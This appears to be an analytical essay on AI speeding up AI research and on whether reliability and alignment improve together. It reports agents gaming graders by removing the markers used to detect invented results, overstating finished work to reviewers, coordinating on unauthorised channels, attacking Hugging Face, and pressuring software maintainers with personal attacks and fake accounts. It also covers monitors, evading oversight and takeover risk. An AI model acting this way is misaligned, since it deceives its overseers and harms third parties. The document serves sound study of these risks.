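The models are improving at the design task. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". A design can presumably meet a minimum standard without being something METR wants to use. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it can't easily predict how quickly models will improve at them.

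Developers may find it hard to train models for this kind of work. In METR's design task, the model decides what is worth measuring, and METR's researchers say whether they would use the result. Their opinion is slow and expensive to collect, and it depends on what METR already knows and what it plans to study next. Some of the rejected designs may therefore have failed because the models lacked that context rather than judgment in general.

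In September 2026, OpenAI said that people still set its priorities and decided which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. This division of work may already be changing. In OpenAI's interviews, researchers said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for the initial training of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

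## Do errors stop AI from speeding up its own improvement?

AI research is often a loop in which someone proposes a change to a model or its training, tests it, and keeps it if the results improve. Agents can now do much of this work, but many of their proposals are bad. How much that matters depends mostly on the test.

### How a good test makes up for bad proposals

Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes, 5 of them are real improvements, and the test passes all 5. If the test also wrongly passes 1% of the other 95, the company adopts about one bad change along with the five good ones. If it wrongly passes 20%, the company adopts 19 bad changes, almost four fifths of all the changes it adopts, even though the agent is no less reliable than before.

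Some bad changes only make a program more complicated, while others do real damage. With the stricter test, the model still improves unless the average bad change does more than five times as much harm as a good one does good. With the laxer test, about a quarter as much harm is enough to cancel out all the progress.

As with retries, the quality of the test matters more when successes are rarer. If only one proposal in 100 were a real improvement, the laxer test would pass about 20 bad changes for every good one. Successes also become rarer once researchers have found the easy improvements, even if the agent gets no worse.

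Repeating a test can help a lot. If the laxer test passes 20% of bad changes by chance, running it again on the 24 changes that passed leaves about four bad ones, and a third run leaves fewer than one. All three rounds take about 133 tests in total, compared with 100 for a single round. But if the test measures the wrong thing, the same bad changes will pass every time. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) discusses this problem and calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

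### Loops in which agents edit themselves

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues let a coding agent edit its own scaffold, meaning the software and instructions around the language model. They tested each new version on programming tasks and archived every version that still worked. Later edits could start from any archived version, not just the newest or best. After 80 iterations, the best version solved 50% of the tasks on one benchmark, up from 20%. On another benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

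The larger gain averages less than 0.4 percentage points per iteration, so most proposals presumably added little or nothing. The archive kept them from spoiling later work. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the newest version, the system made much less progress.

The experiment does not show how far such a loop can go. The researchers chose to stop after 80 iterations, and the language model itself never changed. The loop also depended on scores that accurately measured the agent's performance. In a separate experiment, the researchers wanted the agent to stop inventing the results of tests it had not run. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect invented results.

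The Clinical Augmented Intelligence Group had a system repeatedly rewrite its own instructions for finding symptoms in patients' records, but the experiment went wrong because the process did not keep its best results. The group's paper, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), reports that the share of true cases the system found swung between 100% and zero from one iteration to the next. The swings were worst for the rarest symptom, brain fog after COVID, which affected 3% of patients.

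At one point the system missed every case of brain fog but was still 95% accurate. Answering "no" for every patient would have been 97% accurate, so the system must also have wrongly flagged about 2% of patients.

The researchers then added a second agent to guide the process, but it overcorrected and made the swings larger. Letting the process finish and then choosing the best version from all the iterations worked. On brain fog, the chosen version did 331% better than word lists written by experts, and on chest pain it did 7% better. CLAI concludes that it is better not to steer a chaotic process. A simpler explanation is that the original loop always continued from its latest version, even when an earlier one was better.

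How reliably the best version can be chosen depends on the data used to choose it. In a sample of 300 patients, a symptom with 3% prevalence would appear about nine times, so a version that found two more cases by luck could look much better than it is.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies run this loop on a much larger scale, though people still choose most of the directions. Their agents fail at many tasks, as OpenAI's internal data show, but a company can discard the failures and still move faster. To find out whether this is happening at Anthropic, METR's staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and conducting about 15 interviews. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

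METR concluded that Anthropic was probably progressing twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

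*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. Other reasonable analyses gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and most fitted the data about equally well. METR's team was not unanimous, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

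The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The choice of models matters too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The writer Benjamin Todd considered that jump in the spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and listed several explanations other than AI speeding up research. The score might be a fluke, Anthropic might be catching up with its rivals, or it might have made an unusually large one-off increase in training compute.

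Later evidence has weakened some of these explanations. Newer models that Anthropic had not released also scored above the old trend, so a single lucky result is a less likely explanation. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The possibility that Anthropic was catching up is harder to rule out, because a slow period before October 2025 would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration.

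### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, although it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. At 80%, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast if the overall speedup is 1.9 times, or about 1.3 times as fast if the true figure is 1.4.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about the 80% figure, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Brinsa reports that one researcher used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led people to try far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress.

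Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. METR also relied on Anthropic's records and did not try the unreleased models itself.

Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below a twofold speedup, which it considered more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July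 models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

These findings are good evidence that errors have not stopped agents from speeding up AI research, but weaker evidence about how much agents can do without people. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". AECI also measures progress mostly on tasks with clear answers, where automatic tests help most. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect how much companies have automated their AI research.

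### A different result at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reached nearly the opposite conclusion in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind credited Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

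Some of Google's leaders described the situation differently. In the same week, co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was starting on the loop of recursive self-improvement, with researchers and models working together on the next version, according to 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026). In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release, but he did not claim that the loop ran on its own (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

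These statements can all be true. AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up progress, because improvements get harder to find. If the same number of researchers would make 20% less progress this year than last year without AI, and AI made up the difference, progress would hold steady and AI would be a major factor in it. Kavukcuoglu also spoke after Google had released three more models, and the pace may have changed by then.

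Frequent releases are not good evidence of faster progress, however. Faisal notes that Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks, each with a different balance of speed and depth. A company can do that by adapting one advance to several uses.

The companies' reasons for speaking also differ. In a safety report, a company has to state whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for more precautions, and FutureSearch reports that Google listed both of its thresholds for automated AI research as "not reached". Someone interviewed about a successful product doesn't have to apply such a definition. DeepMind's measured trend is therefore better evidence than its chief's later remark, at least for the period up to October. The difference from Anthropic might be real, or might result from the companies' different indices and baselines.

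### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if progress at Anthropic has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more than that, because research labour is only one of several inputs to a better model.

A model improves partly because the company uses more computation to train it and partly because researchers find ways to get more out of each unit of computation. These discoveries are called compute multipliers. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra progress has to come from finding multipliers faster. Let x be the overall speed-up and s the share of earlier progress that came from multipliers. The rate of finding them must then rise by a factor of

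m = 1 + (x − 1)/s

Doubling the total rate of progress means finding multipliers three times as fast if they accounted for half of earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they accounted for two thirds. Cotra gives the same range, then widens it to between two and three times because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so that

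progress on multipliers = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

With the same compute for experiments, a twofold to threefold gain in progress then requires four to nine times as much labour. The table shows how the result changes with the overall speed-up and the exponent on labour. The exponent of 0.55 comes from a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

| Overall speed-up | Multipliers' share of earlier progress | Speed-up in finding multipliers | Labour gain, exponent 0.5 | Labour gain, exponent 0.55 |
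|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | one half | 3 | 9 | 7.4 |
| 2 | two thirds | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 1.4 | one half | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 1.4 | two thirds | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The labour gain depends less on the exponents than on the overall speed-up. If the true speed-up is 1.4, as in the estimate that includes all developers' models, the labour gain is about threefold instead of six- to ninefold.

Cotra also adjusts for the fact that faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the company needs more and more labour just to keep its new pace. After several months, the necessary gain might be about tenfold. By tenfold, Cotra means that each researcher works as if they had ten days for every day that passes outside. This is more useful than having ten researchers, because a team of ten spends much of its time coordinating.

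This implies that agents have taken over nearly everything researchers do. If agents did 80% of a researcher's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the researcher would be only five times as fast. A tenfold gain requires agents to take over or speed up at least 90% of the work. Researchers can gain some speed by dropping the slow tasks, but then they are no longer doing the same job.

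### Checks on the tenfold estimate

Anthropic's staff estimated in October that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster, close to Cotra's figure. But the estimate came from informal emoji polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence, according to Brinsa. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of model use at Anthropic for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. People may also be comparing their current speed with how long today's tasks would have taken by hand, although they would never have done many of those tasks without AI.

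Code output is easier to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but others at METR disagreed. The inference depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old. One reply to Kwa argued that people test more ideas than before but find good ones about as often, so much of the extra code goes into ideas that don't work out.

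A randomised experiment avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. This pilot had no group working without AI, so the total gain from AI could be much larger. But a script's running time is unusually easy to measure, and a whole research programme would probably benefit less.

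A gain well above twofold is therefore plausible, but no independent measurement supports a tenfold gain. Cotra gets the tenfold figure by assuming that Anthropic's progress doubled, mainly because of AI, and then working out how much labour that would take. If the measured acceleration is too high or has other causes, the labour estimate is also too high.

### Compute for experiments

The calculation also leaves out any extra compute for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this is a serious omission. If agents let researchers try many more ideas, a company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but training compute is not the same as all the compute a company uses for research.

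Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If the company increases both inputs by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. AI's share of the total acceleration then falls from 80% to 44% (55% of 80%). The labour gains in the table would also be much smaller, because finding multipliers three times as fast would take only three times as much labour, along with three times as much research compute.

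This result depends on how easily Anthropic could get the compute. If each additional chip cost more than the last, or had to be diverted from serving customers, the company would have added less compute and AI's share would be higher. The result also depends partly on what we count as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, the whole gain would disappear without AI, but almost half of it would also disappear without the extra compute. The distinction matters for the future because the company can't keep tripling its research compute as easily as it can copy an agent.

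Labour and compute may also be harder to substitute for each other than these models assume. Under one stricter formula, the rate of progress is 1/(0.5/labour + 0.5/compute), with both inputs starting at 1. Ten times the labour would then speed up progress only 1.8 times, and unlimited labour could at most double it. If this formula were right, more labour alone could not have made researchers find multipliers 2.5 or 3 times as fast, so Anthropic would also have had to increase its compute.

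Perfectly reliable agents would not remove this limit. Without an agent, a researcher might spend four days writing the code for an experiment, four days waiting for it to run and two days deciding what to do next. An agent that writes the code in 0.8 days, half of it spent fixing its own mistakes, would cut the total from ten days to 6.8. An agent that made no mistakes would cut it to 6.4 days, about 6% less. Keeping the agent that makes mistakes but halving the waiting time would cut it to 4.8 days.

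Unreliability slows progress more when it wastes the experiments themselves. If hidden bugs spoil a fifth of all runs, an AI company loses a fifth of its research compute, which would slow software progress by about 10% in Greenblatt's model. If failures waste half of all research labour, progress is about a third slower than it would be with reliable agents. These are large slowdowns for an AI company, but neither would stop AI from speeding up its own improvement.

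### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

In Interconnects, Lambert grants that agents will automate engineering and basic model research, and he expected 2026 to be "a huge step". But a runaway process also requires that models keep improving their successors, that each improvement leads to a bigger one, and that nothing makes the process less efficient along the way. Lambert thinks friction will break all three conditions.

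Part of the friction comes from the tests. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a fixed set of text, but a new model has to be better at many things at once. Lambert says that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. For example, if a change that helps one skill has an independent 5% chance of damaging each of 20 others, it will damage at least one of them 64% of the time, and a test of only the first skill would miss the damage.

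Each additional agent may also contribute less than the one before. Lambert points out that a researcher can direct three or four agents well, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. If each agent picked one of 1,000 possible ideas at random, 100 agents would come up with about 95 different ideas and 1,000 agents about 632. The next 9,000 agents would add only about 368 more. In practice, some ideas are much more obvious than others, so agents would repeat each other even more.

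Finally, people will keep deciding who gets the most expensive resources. Lambert doubts that companies would let agents spend billions of dollars on experiments without supervision, though he considers this a smaller source of friction than the others. All of these problems would remain even if agents stopped making mistakes.

Errors can make AI much less efficient at improving itself without stopping that improvement from accelerating. Suppose a company's models take 12 months to double in capability, and without errors each later doubling would take 20% less time than the last. If errors halved that saving, the next two doublings would still take only 10.8 and 9.7 months. Doublings would take longer over time only if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than AI's ability to speed up the work. Progress would be linear only if each doubling took twice as long as the last.

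METR's evidence favours this reply for now. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details. But the AECI data show a single increase in pace, not yet the series of ever-shorter doublings that a runaway process would produce. DeepMind's steady trend fits Lambert's view better.

Lambert's description of progress as "more linear than exponential" is also easy to misread, because the same progress can look linear on a capability index such as AECI and exponential when measured by time horizons. His prediction is easier to test by checking whether growth on either measure keeps speeding up. He expects the era of lossy self-improvement to last a few years, so a single fast year doesn't refute his prediction.

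### How forecasts include reliability

Some forecasts account for reliability when choosing which time horizon to extrapolate. The AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses METR's 80% horizon instead of the 50% one to estimate when AI could take over a company's programming. It then simulates how much that automation would speed up further research.

The delay from the stricter standard depends on how fast the horizon grows. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and shows how long agents would need to reach a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. This goal is an example, not the one in the AI Futures Model. The 80% row uses GPT-5's measured gap, and the 99% row assumes a constant hazard.

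| Required success rate | Doublings needed | Wait if every doubling takes 3.6 months | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.6 | 20 months | 16 months |
| 80% | 8.1 | 29 months | 21 months |
| 99% | 11.8 | 42 months | 26 months |

Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds nine months if growth is steady but less than five if it accelerates, because the extra doublings come at the end, when each takes the least time. People who expect AI to speed up its own development therefore have less reason than others to expect a long delay from a stricter threshold.

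This assumes that agents below the threshold can already speed up research. If only agents that succeed 99% of the time were useful, progress would stay at its old pace until they arrived, and the wait would be closer to 42 months than 26. But Anthropic's research appears to have sped up with agents that still need supervision, which suggests that less reliable agents are useful too. Mowshowitz says the reported doubling of progress is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

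The choice of tasks can change the projected date more than the choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate. If the 80% horizon is 33 times shorter on real company work than on benchmarks, as Naam estimates for OpenAI, agents need five more doublings to reach the same goal. At a steady 3.6 months per doubling, that adds a year and a half.

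## Do reliability and alignment improve together?

An agent reliable enough to take over a company's research might not do the research the company wants. If its aims differed from its developers', greater reliability would only make it better at pursuing its own aims.

Suppose a company tells an agent to free up space on a shared disk without deleting files that other teams need. The table shows four ways the agent could behave. A misaligned agent counts as "reliable" if it dependably achieves what it is trying to do, even if nobody asked for that.

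| | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Deletes only files that nobody needs, every time | Tries to spare files that others need, but sometimes misjudges which those are |
| Misaligned | Always frees the space, by deleting the largest files whoever needs them | Tries to delete the largest files whoever needs them, but often fails |

Either unreliable agent would move into the left-hand column if it made fewer mistakes. The other teams would then lose fewer files if the agent was trying to spare their files, but more if it wasn't. The company may not know which agent it has, because both sometimes delete a file that somebody needs.

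Making fewer mistakes per step also helps an agent complete long tasks whatever its aims. If a plan has 300 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the plan about 5% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the plan about 74% of the time, whether the plan is to repair a hospital's booking system or to break into it. If agents attempted harmful plans of this kind as often as before, about fifteen times as many would succeed. Developers would have to make such attempts about fifteen times rarer to keep the number of successes the same.

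Oversight can stop harmful plans more often than wanted ones. If a monitor had a 1% chance at each step of stopping a harmful plan and never interrupted a wanted one, the more reliable agent would still complete 74% of wanted plans but less than 4% of harmful ones. This assumes that the monitor's chance of stopping a harmful plan is independent from step to step, but an agent that had found a way to get one step past the monitor could probably get the next one past it too.

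Whether reliability and alignment improve together also depends on how alignment is defined. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines it as whether a model "reliably acts as intended" and respects its limits. By that definition, an unreliable agent is already partly misaligned, so making it more reliable also makes it somewhat more aligned. It is less clear that reliability improves alignment in the narrower sense of what an agent is trying to do.

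### Why they might improve together

Many of the harms that users report look like blunders. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a public database from Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier, which could give a report several labels, labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness (roughly, going further than the user wanted), 17.2% as destructive actions, 6% as reward hacking and 0.4% as hidden backdoors. Nobody has verified the reports, and the database probably understates deception because users notice a deleted folder more easily than a hidden backdoor. Still, an agent that understood its instructions better and checked what a file was for before deleting it would presumably cause fewer of the reported incidents.

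Agents may also cheat because they can't do the task. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

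If inability causes cheating, more capable agents should cheat less on the same tasks. Suppose an agent never cheats on tasks it can do and cheats on 30% of those it can't. If it can do 60% of its tasks, it cheats on 12% of all its tasks. If it improves until it can do 95%, it cheats on only 1.5%. But if its users then give it harder work, of which it can do only 60%, the rate returns to 12%, because its disposition to cheat on tasks it can't do hasn't changed.

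### Rules that disappear in a summary

An agent may also break a rule because a summary of its earlier work left the rule out of its context. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often this leads an agent to do something its operator has forbidden.

Each of Chen's nine tasks began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of harmless work and then a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke a rule when the full history was in the context. After the history was summarised once, they broke the rule in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 but zero for GLM-5.1, though each model had only 27 runs per condition.

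The agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but they broke it 38% of the time when the summary left it out. Agents that lost the rule therefore behaved much like models that had never received one, which did the forbidden thing in 47% of runs. The length of the history did not cause the violations, at least for GLM-5.1. That model obeyed the rule throughout a long history without a summary, broke it in 60% of runs with a summary that omitted it, and obeyed it again when Chen put the rule back.

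Whether an agent broke a rule depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. On five tasks with company-specific rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and 53% when it used DeepSeek's. An operator who tested only the acting model could therefore conclude that it was safe and then see it fail when a different model wrote the summaries.

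This is a failure of both reliability and alignment. The agent responds differently to the same request depending on whether its context has been summarized, and it does something its operator forbade. But fixing it doesn't require changing the model's goals. Chen's software copied the rule back into the context after every summary, which took about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero.

The experiment probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary use, because Chen kept the summaries very short. In a separate test, violations rose from 7% to 28% as the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15. The effect also depends on where the model learned the rule. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, such as writing emails only in English, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing private data. Models seem to have learned those norms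 in training, so they don't need a reminder in the context.

### Why they might come apart

Developers can reward only the success they can detect. Let s be the share of tasks an agent really completes and f the share of its failures that a grader passes by mistake. The agent then earns a reward on a share of tasks equal to

s + (1 − s)f

An agent can increase its reward by raising s, its chance of doing a task properly, or f, the chance that a failure passes as a success. On a hard task that is difficult to check, s might be 10% and f 30%. Raising s by ten percentage points then adds 7 points to the reward, while raising f by ten points adds 9. On an easy task with a good check, where s is 90% and f is 5%, the same increases add 9.5 points and 1 point. An equal increase in f adds more to the reward whenever f is greater than s, so the incentive to make failures look successful should be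 strongest on hard tasks with weak checks.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes this pattern in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, hard-to-check tasks, the models often skipped the difficult parts, played down problems and said they had finished. On one task, which was to reproduce a research paper's results and test some extensions, Opus 4.5 often left out substantial parts without saying so in its report. When asked directly whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not.

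Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helped on simple work, but on harder projects the agent's write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewer that the agent had done things it hadn't. Runs in which the agent cheated could accomplish less and still look better. The essay calls this behaviour "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it to the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. It describes the behaviour as a mix of habits that training rewarded rather than a hidden plan.

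This account rests mainly on one researcher's experience with unusually long and difficult tasks, and the author admits that it isn't always clear whether a failure is one of alignment or ability. The author gives this behaviour about a 70% chance of falling greatly within a year and a 45% chance of almost disappearing, on tasks of similar relative difficulty. But the author thinks similar misalignment is very likely to persist where even experts often disagree about the quality of the work. If that is right, agents could become reliable and honest in programming while remaining misleading about research strategy.

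Better tests may not reveal the problem. In their review of research on long tasks, Chen and colleagues warn that the step-by-step signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share assumptions about what counts as progress. If so, an agent that had learned to satisfy the training signals would also look good in evaluation.

Learning to cheat may also make models misbehave in other ways. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic published research in August showing that models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misalignment.

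Some harmful acts also require competence. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack to pressure him into changing his mind. A less capable agent might have failed to find material for the attack or to publish it.

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect these risks to grow. More capable models can do more reasoning that nobody can read, which makes a seriously misaligned model more likely to go unnoticed. Companies also give more capable models more work and more access, with less supervision. Finally, a more capable model is more likely to succeed if it tries to sabotage research or escape its developers' control.

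Greater reliability leads people to give agents more access. A manager who finds errors in a tenth of an agent's reports will read all of them, but one who has found none in a year will probably stop reading them. That saves money if the agent is aligned, but it also removes the check that would have caught a misaligned agent.

The essay's rough guess is that, if a company took no special precautions, AIs that triple the pace of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The figure rises to 5% for AIs that speed up research tenfold and 25% for AIs that can only just fully automate it. These are one author's judgements, but their relative sizes matter for the debate about self-improvement, because the estimated risk is twenty times higher for a tenfold speed-up than for a threefold one.

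### Accidents or wrong aims

Hägele and colleagues separated errors that repeat across runs from errors that vary between them. They expect future failures to look more like "industrial accidents" than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained the model to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry while the reactor melts down.

Hägele and colleagues argue that a model that predicts text is not naturally an optimiser, meaning a system that consistently steers towards one goal. Developers have to train it to act like one, and also to pursue the right goal. The researchers don't know which of these two traits will be more robust as models grow. But if a model needs a lot of training to pursue any goal consistently, it is less likely to develop a harmful goal by itself and pursue it for months.

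They don't conclude that misalignment matters less. They still worry that developers will specify goals badly and train them into a model, so they want relatively more research on reward hacking. Redwood Research largely agrees, since the "apparent-success-seeking" it describes also comes from faulty rewards and doesn't require a single coherent aim.

Methods that make agents more consistent could make this problem worse. Majority voting, for example, makes an agent more likely to do whatever it already does most of the time. If an agent has a 10% chance of rewriting a test instead of fixing the program, a vote among eleven independent copies would cut that chance to about 0.03%, but if the chance is 70%, the vote would raise it to 92%.

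The results can't show how likely a hidden aim is, because the method needs a known right answer to measure errors against. The share of failures that vary also doesn't measure how serious the failures are, and one deliberate act of sabotage could do more damage than many accidents.

### How cheating varies between models

The broadest recent comparison of cheating is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. Faisal reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

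| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The most capable models rank near the top. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's capability index among the models in its recent test of office work, rank first and joint fifth here. Newer models also did better than older ones from the same company. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, "Flash" models are smaller and faster, so the Gemini difference may reflect size as well as age.

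Capability is probably not the whole explanation, because the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic. Fable 5.2 also ties with Opus 5.5, even though Fable is Anthropic's stronger line. Some companies may put more effort into training against cheating. Newer models are usually more capable and have also had more of this training, so a ranking can't separate the effects of capability and training.

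The differences between the best models are also uncertain, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 both scored almost exactly 4%. A model would score 4% if it cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheated at random in one run out of 25. A developer could find and remove the first kind of fault because it is consistent, whereas a model with the second kind could cheat in any scenario.

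Some of the behaviour Gray Swan counts may be mistakes. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. To tell whether the agent disregarded the other team's needs or made a mistake, we would need to know whether it knew about that team.

A model that behaves well on one test won't necessarily behave well on another. Gray Swan also measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Google's newest models were among the most resistant. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports attack success rates of 2.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% against Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

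*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety scores follow capability by combining models' results on ordinary benchmarks into one capability score and correlating it with their scores on various safety benchmarks. Many correlated strongly, so a company could report progress on safety when its models had only become more capable. Others showed little relationship, and scores on some measures of hazardous knowledge got worse as capability rose. The models in that study are now old, but its method would be useful for analyzing Gray Swan's results. If capability predicted cheating almost perfectly, ranking models by how much they cheat would add little to an ordinary benchmark. The interesting models would be those that cheat much more or less than others of equal ability.

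### The UK institute's replays

AISI also tested agents with more dangerous skills, studying whether they cheated on cybersecurity tasks. An AI monitor read each agent's reasoning and actions and flagged anything that broke the rules or went outside the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its figures as lower limits because the monitor can miss cases.

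In July 2026, one of AISI's tests affected real people. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and that the test ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with several models. An agent took unauthorised action on the live internet in nine of Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and in one of the 79 runs with other models.

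In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. The plan was long and competent, so it is hard to explain as a slip. But Mythos 5 stayed within its limits in 34 runs of the same task, so its misconduct was inconsistent. A tester who ran the task five times would have had a 31% chance of seeing no misconduct.

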